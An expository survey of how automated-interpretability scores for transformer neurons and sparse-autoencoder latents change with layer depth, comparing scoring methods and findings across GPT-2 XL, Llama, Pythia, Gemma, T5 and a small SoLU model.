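# How interpretability scores of neurons and dictionary latents vary across network depth

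## Layers, units and how an explanation is scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to explain the parts of another. Researchers pick a small component inside a network and collect text on which it is active. They show that text to a second model, which writes a short description of it, such as "names of months". The same model or another one then uses only the description to predict the component's activity on new text. The description gets a higher score when the predictions are closer to the actual activity. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older GPT-2 XL.

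A network has such components at every layer. Studies have found conflicting trends in how the average score changes with depth, and it remains unclear how much of any change comes from the networks and how much from the scoring.

### Layers and the residual stream

The networks are transformers, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A transformer first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix called the unembedding to get one number for every token in the vocabulary. The highest numbers correspond to the most likely next tokens.

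Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" can pick up the fact that "river" came earlier. The other part, the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream h after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

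h(ℓ) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

where h(0) is the embedding. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out. A fact about the current token that layer 2 adds can still be there at layer 40.

Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total. Layer 12 is halfway through a 24-layer model but a quarter of the way through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

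### Neurons and dictionary latents

The components being explained, here called units, are either neurons or dictionary latents. A neuron is one coordinate of an MLP block's hidden layer, which is typically four times as wide as the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has a 1,600-dimensional residual stream and 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 MLP blocks, for a total of 307,200 neurons.

Each neuron has two vectors, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) calls the key and the value. The model takes the dot product of the residual stream with the key, which measures how well the stream matches a learned pattern, and passes the result through a nonlinear function to get the neuron's activation. It then multiplies the value by the activation and adds the product to the stream. The block's output is the sum of these products over all its neurons, plus a constant. An explanation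 of a neuron normally describes the tokens and contexts for which its activation is large.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for singling out MLP coordinates rather than the 1,600 coordinates of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each MLP coordinate separately, which makes those axes special. The residual stream's axes are not special in this way, because one could rotate the stream, along with the matrices around it, without changing the model's behaviour. Even for MLP coordinates, the argument only makes it plausible that a neuron stands for one thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate strongly on several apparently unrelated things, so no single short sentence will describe them well. The leading hypothesis for why this happens, superposition, is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons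 by giving the concepts overlapping directions in its activation space.

Dictionary latents are an attempt to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active latents out of many. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an activation vector x goes in and the SAE computes

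c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of c is the activation of one latent, each row of the matrix M is that latent's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation in c, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and the constant α sets the balance between the two. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, one of their models, has 512 dimensions, so a dictionary of twice that size has 1,024 latents. Later dictionaries are far larger. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of about 131,000 latents for each layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, of which a few dozen are active on a typical token. (Much of the literature calls latents "features".)

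An SAE can take its activations from several places in the model, and the choice changes what "late" means. Suppose an early MLP block adds a vector that marks the text as German, and no later layer removes it. An SAE on the residual stream at layer 5 may well learn a latent for German text, and an SAE at layer 40 may too, because the vector is still in the residual stream. A latent in the late residual stream can therefore reflect anything the model has computed up to that point, including something as simple as the current token's identity.

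A late MLP neuron, by contrast, takes the whole residual stream as input, so earlier layers influence it, but its own contribution is computed only in that layer. In the example, a survey of neurons would count the German-detecting neurons once, at their early layer, while a survey of residual-stream latents could count a German latent at dozens of layers. Averages over late latents therefore mix information from earlier layers with newly computed information. This alone could make a trend that is steep for neurons shallow for latents, even in the same model. SAEs on the output of an MLP block are closer to neurons in this respect, because they decompose only what a single layer adds.

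### From activations to a sentence

Researchers first run the model over a large sample of text and record each unit's activation at every token. Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens. Cunningham's group skipped any latent whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so a published average covers only units that are active often enough to study.

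Studies differ in which examples they show the explainer, the model that writes the description. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues used the 20 passages with the highest activations out of 50,000. Cunningham and colleagues also found the top 20, but gave GPT-4 five of them with the activation number for each token and asked when the unit fires. Paulo and colleagues showed 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, marking the active tokens and listing their strengths after each passage. They asked for a concise description and forbade lists of alternatives. They preferred to draw the passages from the whole range of activation strengths. For one latent, the explanation based on the top passages alone was about buffers, things that separate or protect, while the one based on a wider sample also included "buff" and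 the television character Buffy.

The explainer returns a phrase or a sentence, an activation-based explanation, so called because it comes from text on which the unit is active. It is a hypothesis about a correlation. As OpenAI noted in its summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, it covers neither the mechanism that makes the unit fire nor the downstream effects. A neuron that fires on full stops might be raising the chance that the next word begins with a capital letter, and "full stops" would still be a correct explanation of this kind. (Output-based descriptions, which start from the tokens a unit makes more or less likely, address that gap.)

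In the final, testing step, a scorer, also a language model, receives the explanation along with passages that the explainer did not see. The scorer's task depends on which score is being computed.

### Simulation

For a simulation score, the scorer predicts the unit's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. It runs from −1 to 1, and an explanation that carries no information scores about 0.

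In an invented example, a unit is active on words for ending something, strongly on "stop" and more weakly on "quit". Its real activations in the six-token passage "Never ever stop or quit smoking" are 0, 0, 8, 0, 4, 0. The explainer produces the explanation "the word 'stop'", so the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0.

The real activations average 2, so their deviations from the mean are −2, −2, 6, −2, 2, −2, and the squares of these add up to 56. The predictions average 1.67. Their deviations are −1.67 everywhere except at "stop", where it is 8.33, and the squares add up to 83.3. Multiplying the two sets of deviations token by token and adding the products gives 60. The correlation is then

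60 / √(56 × 83.3) ≈ 0.88

This is a high score for an explanation that missed one of the two active tokens. The large activation at "stop" dominates the sum, and the four tokens where both series are zero also raise the score. A false alarm lowers the score more than a miss. If the scorer had also predicted 10 at "smoking", the correlation would have dropped to about 0.46. The absolute size of the predictions has no effect, so predicting 1 instead of 10 at "stop" would still give 0.88.

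Actual scores vary widely. Among the first five latents in Cunningham and colleagues' dictionary for layer 1 of the residual stream, an explanation about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is slightly worse than having no information.

Bills and colleagues also tested explanations by replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model ran, then measuring how much the model's output changed. They considered this stricter test a better standard than correlation, but it required a lot of compute, and they found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for it.

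### Which passages to test on

A simulation score depends heavily on which passages are used, because most units are inactive most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues scored each latent on ten fragments of 64 tokens, 640 tokens in all. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand would be active less than once, on average, in that much randomly chosen text. If it never fires, the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the variation in the real activations, which is then zero.

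Researchers get around this in two ways. Top-and-random scoring mixes passages from among the unit's strongest activations with passages picked at random. Cunningham and colleagues used five of each. Random-only scoring leaves out the top passages, though Cunningham and colleagues still required their random fragments to show some variation in activation. Top-and-random scores mostly reflect how well the explanation separates strong activity from almost none. Random-only scores reflect the full range of activity, including the weak activations that are far more common than the strong ones. Cunningham and colleagues thought random passages were preferable given a large enough sample, but expected them to understate the true correlation at the sample sizes they could use. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason to report top-and-random scores. If neurons are polysemantic, there may be no simple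 explanation of everything a neuron does, but it is still useful to know whether the method can explain the neuron's strongest behaviour.

Bills et al. and Cunningham et al. both found that random-only scores are lower than top-and-random scores, so a random-only score from one study cannot be compared with a top-and-random score from another, regardless of layer.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must produce a number for every token. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed two tests that need less, and Paulo and colleagues developed them further. Both tests treat an explanation as a classifier that should pick out the text on which the unit is active and reject the rest.

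In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and judges whether each one activates the unit, without having to identify the token responsible. One worked example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt uses the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski counts as activating, while one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* does not.

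Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens within a passage. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. With the same explanation, marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches are wrong, even though the sentence is about football. In EleutherAI's version, the researchers made the wrong examples by moving the marks to tokens that did not activate the unit.

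Chance is 0.5 on both tests, but studies use different measures. Paulo and colleagues report accuracy over 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, with ten activating passages from each tenth of the unit's activation range. When they gave the scorer random explanations, the median accuracy was 0.51 on both tests. EleutherAI's earlier detection test had 50 activating passages and 20 others, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. The group therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes and gives such a scorer 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used AUC for both tests, with activating passages only from the top of the range. For detection, AUC is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen activating passage above a randomly chosen non-activating one.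 A detection score of 0.75 in one study need not mean the same as 0.75 in another, and a simulation score of 0.75 is much further from chance than either.

Detection and fuzzing can score the same explanation differently. EleutherAI's example is a latent that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "won't", and "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers phrases like "bus stop". The broad explanation names the right token, which is most of what fuzzing measures, but leaves out the context. Paulo and colleagues therefore expect explanations with the right tokens but the wrong contexts to do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common. They recommend using both because each of these scores has its own weaknesses.

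### Three claims about depth

The usual picture of what layers do goes back to the 2022 paper on softmax linear units. Elhage and colleagues trained models of up to 64 layers with a modified activation function, meant to make neurons easier to read, and inspected the neurons by hand. Early neurons seemed to assemble tokens into meaningful words or distinguish uses of the same token, such as "die" in German and "die" in Dutch. They found more abstract neurons in the middle layers, including one that fired on numbers only when the numbers counted people. Late neurons seemed to turn words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely next, as part of spelling "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues called these findings very preliminary. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a similar order for SAE latents, with word pieces, capitalisation and punctuation at layer 0 and many semantic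 latents at layer 18.

Combined with explanation scores, the picture yields three claims:

1. Early units track particular tokens, and their explanations score well.
2. Middle units represent abstract concepts.
3. Late units score poorly on activation-based explanations.

The first claim has two parts that need not go together, because a unit can track tokens without being easy to explain. A unit that fires on one word should be easy, since every example the explainer sees contains that word, but no short sentence will describe a unit that fires on forty unrelated word pieces. The second claim is about content and doesn't settle how units will score, because an abstract feature can be short to state, such as "numbers that count people". OpenAI offered the third claim as a guess. Its summary of the GPT-2 work reported that the technique did worse on larger models, "possibly because later layers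 are harder to explain".

### Three places a trend could come from

If average scores do change with depth, the most natural interpretation is that the units themselves change. Later units build on earlier ones and may respond to more complicated patterns. They may also have functions that are easy to describe by the next token but hard to describe by the preceding text, as with the "st" neuron. In either case, a low score reflects a property of the model.

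For latents, a trend across layers could also come from the dictionaries. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and these SAEs may differ in quality. The Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,000 latents differ in sparsity, with an average of 30 active latents at layer 0 and 66 at layer 6. Dead latents, which never activate, add a selection effect. In some of the dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained on MLP activations, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, but in the early layers a large fraction were. The average scores for different layers then come from differently selected samples, so they could show a trend even if nothing in the underlying model changed with depth.

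The explainer and the scorer are a third possible source of depth trends. They handle some patterns badly, which produces a trend whenever those patterns are more common at some depths than at others. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding from Bills's group that language models sometimes struggle to notice when a unit depends on the previous or next token rather than the current one. A late-layer unit that followed a simple rule of this kind would get a bad explanation and a low score. The choice of text and test passages can also produce a depth trend if units at one depth fire more rarely than units at another. Cunningham and colleagues raised the units, the dictionary and the automatic method as possible causes of their own late-layer results, but did not decide between them.

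Neurons involve no dictionary, so a trend in their scores has to come from the neurons or from the explaining and scoring. If the latents of the same model show a different trend from its neurons under the same scorer, the cause is harder to identify. The dictionaries are one possible reason, but so is the residual stream, which carries early information forward into every later layer.

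## Scores of neurons by layer

Researchers have scored every neuron in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and a small six-layer model. In all three, average scores fall over the early layers. They stay low or keep falling in GPT-2 XL and the small model, but in Llama they start to rise about a third of the way through.

### Lower scores in later layers

Most of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons were poor. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2024) reports that their average simulation score was 0.151. More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, though OpenAI described most of them as not very interesting. A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and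 little causal effect.

Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell with depth. Neurons in layer 10, about a fifth of the way through the model, averaged 0.147, which is slightly below the average for the whole model, assuming both averages use the same kind of score. If scores had declined steadily from the first layer to the last, layer 10 would have been well above average. So scores probably dropped steeply in the first few layers and changed much less after that.

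OpenAI's guess that larger models score worse because of their later layers assumes that absolute depth affects scores, perhaps because layer 40 can build on the outputs of 39 earlier layers. If scores depended only on relative depth, adding layers would leave the average score unchanged, because half the layers would still be in the second half of the model. Larger models are also wider and better at predicting text, and either difference could make neurons harder to explain at every depth.

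The most detailed numbers by layer come from a much smaller model. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used a graph of tokens, instead of a sentence, to explain each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer transformer. The model used Elhage and colleagues' softmax linear units (SoLU).

For each neuron, Foote and colleagues took the 20 training passages with the highest activations and built the graph from ten of them. Their program finds the most strongly activating token in a passage and trims the text before it to the minimum needed for the neuron to reach half its original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding, one at a time, to identify which ones affect the activation. A small language model, DistilBERT, generates substitutes for these important tokens, and any substitute that still activates the neuron strongly is added to the graph. In one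 finished graph, "except" activates the neuron only when certain other tokens come before it.

The graph then predicts where the neuron will fire in the other ten passages. A neuron fires when its activation exceeds half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are correct, recall is the share of actual firings that the graph predicts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Foote and colleagues compared the graphs with two simpler predictors built from the same ten passages. A token lookup predicts the highest activation recorded for each token and ignores context. An n-gram lookup also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

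| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token lookup F1 | N-gram lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs' F1 fell at every step, from 0.68 to 0.37. An earlier version of the study, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), found a similar fall, from 0.74 to 0.42, in a random sample of 50 neurons per layer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, interpreted the result as a failure to explain the more complex neurons in the later layers of large language models. But the model was tiny, and most of the fall had happened by layer 3.

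No language model wrote or judged these explanations, so GPT-4's weaknesses as an explainer cannot account for the decline. But the graphs are limited by matching exact tokens. One neuron in layer 3 responds to software licensing, which English can state in two words. Its graph has to list tokens and contexts one by one, and it will miss any wording that appeared in neither the ten passages nor DistilBERT's suggestions. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons like this, which respond to abstract concepts in many different wordings. If they are right, some of the decline reflects the limits of token graphs, and English explanations of the same neurons might have scored better.

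### How much the current token explains

Between the first layer and the last, the token lookup's recall fell only from 0.89 to 0.81, but its precision fell from 0.45 to 0.20. Late neurons still fired mostly on tokens that had activated them in the first ten passages. But those tokens also appeared many more times without activating them, so the current token poorly predicted whether a late neuron would fire.

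Of the three methods, only the n-gram lookup had a higher F1 in the last layer than in the first, because its recall doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons needing longer, more specific contexts. A match requires the same six tokens in a row to appear in both halves of a neuron's top passages, so the last layer may also have more neurons that respond to stock phrases or repeated text.

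In a separate experiment, Foote and colleagues took 100 neurons from each layer and removed the preceding text token by token. Activations in later layers depended on text much further back than those in earlier layers. One neuron in layer 4 needed the words "category: reptiles" and then the token "idae" to activate. Scientific names of animal families end in "idae", such as Gekkonidae, the geckos.

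Bills and colleagues also compared explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on every token. They had GPT-4 write further explanations from the table's top entries. If the table predicts a neuron's activations as well as the original explanation does, the explanation has probably captured little beyond which tokens activate the neuron. These comparisons also led the group to neurons whose activations depend on context, including some that respond to similes.

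### A fall and then a rise in Llama

Choi and colleagues surveyed all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 14,336 in each of 32 layers. Llama's MLP blocks multiply two quantities to get each activation, so activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the researchers explained the two signs separately. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring descriptions and used it to write 25 descriptions for each sign of each neuron. A fine-tuned copy of Llama then used each description to predict activations on 20 top passages and five random ones, and they kept the description with the highest simulation score.

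The average of these best scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose. Scores were much higher overall than in GPT-2 XL. The most common scores in a Llama layer were close to 0.5 or higher, compared with close to 0 in most GPT-2 XL layers. In layers 14 to 18, and again in the last two layers, the scores formed two clusters, so the average describes few of the neurons there. The average can rise because more neurons belong to the higher cluster, even if the rest are no easier to explain.

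Part of the rise may come from keeping the best of 25 explanations for each neuron. Choi and colleagues show five explanations of one neuron in the last layer. Four score between 0.01 and 0.28, including a vague one about technical information and official documentation. The fifth, which lists word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scores 0.86. The average of the five is 0.25. If many late neurons follow a simple rule that the explainer usually misses, late layers will score low in a survey with one explanation per neuron and high in one that keeps the best of 25. One example cannot show how common such neurons are.

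The choice of explainer matters less. Choi and colleagues found the same fall and rise with GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning, and with a fine-tuned Llama, on a sample of 2,000 neurons. A human expert's descriptions of 100 neurons averaged 0.55, compared with 0.61 for the automated ones, and tended to score badly on the same neurons. This suggests that low scores come from the neurons or the scorer rather than the explainer.

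The scorer is harder to rule out as an explanation for the shape of the curve. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that a human reader would not recognise. When they used an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B model as the simulator on the same 100 neurons, the average score for the automated descriptions dropped from 0.61 to 0.38. If the size of this drop varies by layer, the curve would have a different shape with the ordinary simulator.

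### Themes in T5's last layer

Smalling and Saberi reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the GPT-2 XL survey in *Interpreting Transformers through Activation Sparsity*, a student project at Stanford. They studied T5, which has a 12-layer encoder that reads the input and a 12-layer decoder that writes the answer. Among the decoder layers they tried, the last seemed to have the most interpretable neurons.

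They ran 10,570 questions through a version of T5 fine-tuned for question answering, and counted the ten most active neurons in a layer as firing. They kept only neurons that fired between 1% and 2% of the time, to exclude those that fired on everything or hardly ever. They then used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the tokens associated with each neuron had a theme. In the last decoder layer, it found one for 117 of 298 neurons, or 39%.

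This test is much easier than simulation because GPT-3.5 did not have to predict activity on new text and could name up to three themes. The prompt's example of a successful answer mixed Italian food with infrastructure. Smalling and Saberi noted that the neurons that passed almost always had several themes. One had "immunology, photosynthesis, chloroplasts" and another combined German geography with historical figures.

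The lists for decoder neurons also consisted of tokens the model was producing, while the GPT-2 XL explanations came from text the model had already read. A late neuron that helps choose the next word, like Elhage and colleagues' "st" neuron, may promote words with an obvious theme even when the preceding text has none. This may explain why T5's last layer is easy to interpret and GPT-2 XL's later layers are hard. Smalling and Saberi had no good explanation for the T5 result, though they noted that the last layer was also among those with the fewest active neurons.

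### Image networks and architecture

Researchers have often scored units in image networks against a fixed list of concepts, and the list affects how scores change with depth. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the parts of an image where a unit was active with human labels for colours, textures, objects and other concepts. Early units mostly matched colours and textures. Detectors for objects and their parts appeared mainly in later layers, and the number of different concepts that units matched grew with depth. But the list had only eleven colours and hundreds of objects, so object detectors had far more labels to match. An early unit that responds to curves at a certain angle would count as uninterpretable because the list has no label for such curves.

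Late layers of image networks can be hard to interpret. When researchers first studied the image classifier InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that problems with the original architecture had overloaded the later layers, and that weak interpretability tools made them seem even harder to interpret.

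If Cammarata's explanation is right, the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's last layer had little to do with depth. GPT-2 XL and Llama also differ in architecture, including how their MLP blocks compute activations. Architecture could therefore explain some of the difference between their curves, although nobody has shown in language models the kind of effect Cammarata describes in InceptionV1.

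### The 2026 case for neurons

Cammarata, who had the initial idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, now argues that most neurons in language models are understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarises the claim as about 90% of neuron poles having one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A single percentage for a whole model does not show how neurons vary with depth, because the remaining 10% could be spread evenly over the layers or concentrated in a few of them.

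The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To test sparsity, the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer on each token and set the others to zero. They used a Qwen model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. They did this in every layer at once, so the result does not show whether some layers need more neurons than others.

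In a reply, inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, while the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction would then involve more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron were as easy to explain as in a smaller one.

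Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, compared layers by what neurons add to the residual stream rather than by interpretability scores. By moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

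One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of the same Llama model that Choi and colleagues surveyed. The neuron adds "John" when the model is recalling either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Choi and colleagues' description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Outputs can therefore keep their meaning across layers even if activation scores change with depth.

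### Differences in method

The language-model surveys all scored different models, and they varied in what they counted as an explanation and how they scored it.

| Survey | Model | Neurons | Explanation | Measure | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | 307,200 | Short text by GPT-4 | Simulation score | Falls |
| Foote and colleagues | SoLU model, 6 layers | 18,432 | Graph of tokens | F1 on firing tokens | Falls from 0.68 to 0.37 |
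| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 32 layers | 458,752, both signs | Best of 25 short texts | Simulation score | Falls to layer 11, then rises |
| Smalling and Saberi | T5 decoder, 12 layers | 298 in the last layer | Up to three themes | Share with a theme | Highest in the last layer, among those tried |

All four studies focus on strong activations. Three base their explanations on the passages that activate a neuron most, and Smalling and Saberi count only the ten most active neurons in a layer. The trend with depth could be different for weaker activations. Foote and colleagues tested their graphs only on top-activating passages, so even their precision figures exclude the ordinary text in which a neuron should not activate.

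The surveys also differ in how they treat neurons with several unrelated behaviours, which could matter most in the early layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found that many early neurons each activate for a large collection of unrelated word sequences, and it found signs that the first quarter of MLP layers relies on superposition substantially more than the rest. Neurons that respond to many unrelated sequences should be hard to explain, yet early layers scored best in Foote and colleagues' survey.

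One reason may be the format of the explanations, since a token graph, unlike a short sentence, can have any number of separate branches. One of Foote and colleagues' graphs covers unrelated phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish, and the method does not penalise this. SoLU also discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, which should make early neurons with many behaviours rarer in that model than in an ordinary one.

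Neither point applies to GPT-2 XL or Llama, where the explanations were short texts and early layers still scored relatively well. The reliance on top passages may have raised their scores. If one of a neuron's behaviours produces much stronger activations than the others, the top passages will mostly show that behaviour, and an explanation of that behaviour alone can still get a high score.

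## Scores of dictionary latents by layer

Surveys of dictionary latents have found different trends with depth, as surveys of neurons have, but they show little sign of the decline seen in GPT-2 XL's neurons. The most complete survey, on Gemma 2 9B, found the lowest scores in the first few layers and little change after that. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, latents outscored other directions by the most in the early layers. Of two studies that sampled only a few layers, one found the lowest scores near the middle and the other found the highest scores there.

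### A shrinking lead in Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents at each of the six layers of Pythia-70M's residual stream, using top-and-random passages. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and GPT-3.5 simulated the activations. For comparison, the team scored four other sets of directions the same way: random directions, the residual stream's own coordinates, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. ICA finds the directions along which the distribution of activations looks least like a bell curve, which favours directions whose activations are usually near zero and occasionally large.

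In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than any of these, but their lead then shrank. ICA did about as well in layer 4, the second to last, and the latents were barely ahead in the last layer. The coordinates of the residual stream scored no better than random directions, as expected if its axes are not special.

A shrinking lead is weaker evidence than falling scores, because the lead would also shrink if the other directions became easier to explain. That could have happened with ICA, which selects for the heavy-tailed activity that a sparsity penalty also encourages. Latents with more heavy-tailed activations had slightly better scores (a correlation of about 0.2). Because ICA converges slowly, the researchers ran it on only about 4 million activations, compared with at least 5 million for the SAEs, so extra data does not explain why it caught up.

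The latents also scored higher than the other directions when only random passages were used, especially in the early layers. Their early lead therefore does not depend on including the strongest activations, which are the easiest to predict. Cunningham and colleagues thought this test probably understated the lead, because latents are active less often than the other directions, so a small random sample contains fewer of their activations.

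For the MLP blocks, the researchers compared neurons with latents from dictionaries that had as many latents as there were neurons. Many of the latents scored better than the neurons. This is a rare layer-by-layer comparison of latents and neurons from the same model using the same scorer. It provides little evidence about late layers, however, because most of the dead latents were there. Using separate matrices for encoding and decoding kept more latents alive, but the researchers had not solved the problem for the middle and later layers.

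Even a good average score covers only the information the dictionary captures, and the information it misses affects the model's predictions. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

### Low scores in Gemma's first layers

Paulo and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers and more than a hundred times as many parameters. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain about 300 latents per layer, taken from residual-stream dictionaries of 131,072 latents, and to score the explanations. The median detection and fuzzing scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant from after the first few layers to the end of the model.

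Across the more than 500 latents that the group used to test its methods, the median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86. If scores within a layer vary by a similar amount, chance alone could move the median of 300 latents by about 0.02 in either direction. The flat part of the curve therefore rules out large changes, but a drift of a few hundredths over the remaining layers would be hard to see.

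Paulo and colleagues also published the explanations of eight latents that were strongly active on a short passage of web text. They did not select the latents based on their explanations or scores.

| Layer | Explanation (shortened) | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names and common nouns for people, places and ideas | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0 | Nouns for sports, social groups and objects | 0.70 | 0.57 |
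| 0 | Adjectives for expertise, such as "skilled" | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Feminine pronouns and nouns | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 5 | Pronouns that signal the start of a quotation | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 15 | Personal pronouns | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20 | Phrases about online accounts and transactions | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 40 | Verbs for necessity, ability or opportunity | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Eight latents are too few to show a trend, and the lowest detection score is in layer 40. But the three from layer 0 show how much latents in the same layer can differ. The adjective latent has a narrow explanation that works well. The explanations of the two noun latents are so broad that they also fit many of the wrongly marked tokens, which may be why their fuzzing scores are close to chance. A low median for the layer could mean that it has more latents like these two.

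Sparsity does not seem to explain the dip. Sparser dictionaries generally have more interpretable latents, and the dictionaries for layers 0 to 2 average 30 to 36 active latents, near the bottom of the range. From layer 7 on, the average varies between 30 and 56, sometimes sharply from one layer to the next, yet the scores stay roughly constant.

The survey also leaves out rare latents, because explaining and scoring a latent takes 140 activating passages. In an average layer, about 30% of the latents activated at most 200 times in the 10 million tokens of text, and 15% never activated. In the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never activated. Many latents therefore seemed dead only because the first text contained little that would activate them.

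The curve may be flat largely because of the residual stream. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose note in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) that SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of the stream learn very similar latents, whereas those trained on neighbouring MLP blocks learn separate sets. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found latents in successive layers of Pythia that had similar meanings and often pointed in similar directions. Counting the same latents at layer after layer could keep the average score steady even if the information each layer adds became harder to explain.

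Paulo and colleagues scored Gemma's neurons only for the model as a whole, so these scores can't be compared with those of the latents layer by layer. They counted a neuron as active when it was among the 32 most active on a token. The neurons had median scores of 0.59 for detection and 0.62 for fuzzing, well below those of the latents.

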